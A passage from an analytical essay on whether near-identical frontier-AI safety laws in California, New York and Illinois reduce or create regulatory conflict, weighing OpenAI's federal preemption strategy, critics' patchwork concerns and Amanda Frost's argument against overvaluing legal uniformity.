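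The existing laws only partly fit this plan, since California and New York don't require audits. Most of the duties in these laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which also weakens Lehane's point about small companies.

OpenAI still wants federal law to replace the state laws eventually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the company's June blueprint would write the three states' approach into federal law and then preempt the states. Gizmodo's *OpenAI wants to rewrite its Washington playbook with reverse federalism strategy* is more sceptical, presenting the campaign as an attempt by AI companies to "work the refs". OpenAI's motives are a reason to ask whether the shared standard is strong enough, though they don't settle whether matching laws are useful.

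Opponents of state regulation expect the same laws to lead to conflicting rules. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* warns of "50 competing and inconsistent state frameworks" and argues that Illinois's audits will be inconsistent without a trusted way to evaluate companies. It also quotes Daniel Didech, the Illinois law's lead House sponsor, as saying that "the states shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best.

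Law firms' views fall between these positions. Levi and colleagues see a patchwork of state laws, but suggest that developers work out how to combine their compliance programs. The law firm Akerman thinks Illinois's law may become the national baseline if Congress doesn't act.

The three laws are nearly identical today, so "patchwork" overstates their differences, though the word will fit better if California and New York enact their separate proposals. Even if the laws matched exactly, judges in different states could interpret the same wording differently, a problem Lehane doesn't address. OpenAI's own August request to extend the TFAIA could also undermine the strategy, because the laws would no longer match if California agreed and the other states didn't follow.

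### How much uniformity is worth

Law professor Amanda Frost (2008) argues in *Overvaluing Uniformity* that courts try too hard to agree. She writes about federal statutes that courts in different regions interpret differently, but much of her argument concerns companies that operate across state lines.

Those companies already comply with fifty sets of state laws, she argues, and still flourish. Courts usually disagree about degree, and rarely does one region require what another forbids. For example, federal courts once disagreed about how seriously an employer had to harm a worker who complained of discrimination before the harm counted as illegal retaliation. An employer could satisfy every court by not retaliating at all.

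Frost accepts that the strictest region can end up controlling conduct everywhere. If its reading is too strict, she blames the decision itself and says the result would be worse if every court adopted it. She also distinguishes uniformity from predictability. A company can plan around different rules if each is clear and stable, but it has to guess what a single vague rule requires. Conflicting rulings may even make the law more predictable than no ruling, because people in regions where courts have ruled know which rule applies to them.

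The cost objection is stronger for frontier AI than for the statutes Frost discusses. She relies partly on Arthur Hellman's finding that most unresolved conflicts between federal courts didn't affect organizations working across regions, since many concerned matters such as criminal defendants' rights. But nearly every dispute over a frontier AI framework will affect companies that operate nationwide. Frost herself wants conflicts that cause great expense to end as quickly as possible, though she would rather Congress end them than the courts.

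Her answer about strict regions also works less well for state laws. When a court reads a federal statute too strictly, it misreads a law that Congress passed for the whole country. A New York court, however, could read New York's statute correctly and still change how a company tests models for users in Texas, whose legislature never voted for that rule.

She is right that companies couldn't predict much from one national text full of undefined terms. But her argument that conflicting rulings help depends on courts issuing rulings. If courts decide few cases, developers may face the same unanswered question in three states, and an answer in California would be only weak evidence of what New York might decide.

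Differences between states can also help lawmakers learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's law as an experiment that can provide evidence for federal policy, including on how detailed frameworks should be. If California accepted general descriptions of safeguards while New York required numbers, officials could compare the results.

Breach notification laws did make such a comparison possible. States adopted them on different dates, and in 2011 Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used those differences to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average. They compared states with and without a law, which is easier than comparing states that interpret the same law differently.

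States can compare how different readings of the law work only if companies behave differently in different states. If every developer followed New York's reading nationwide, nobody would see how California's more relaxed reading worked. Following the strictest reading everywhere makes legal differences easier for companies to manage, but it also means states learn less from those differences. States would learn more from differences in what their own officials and auditors do. From 2028, for example, Illinois's auditors may find broken promises that officials in California and New York have missed.
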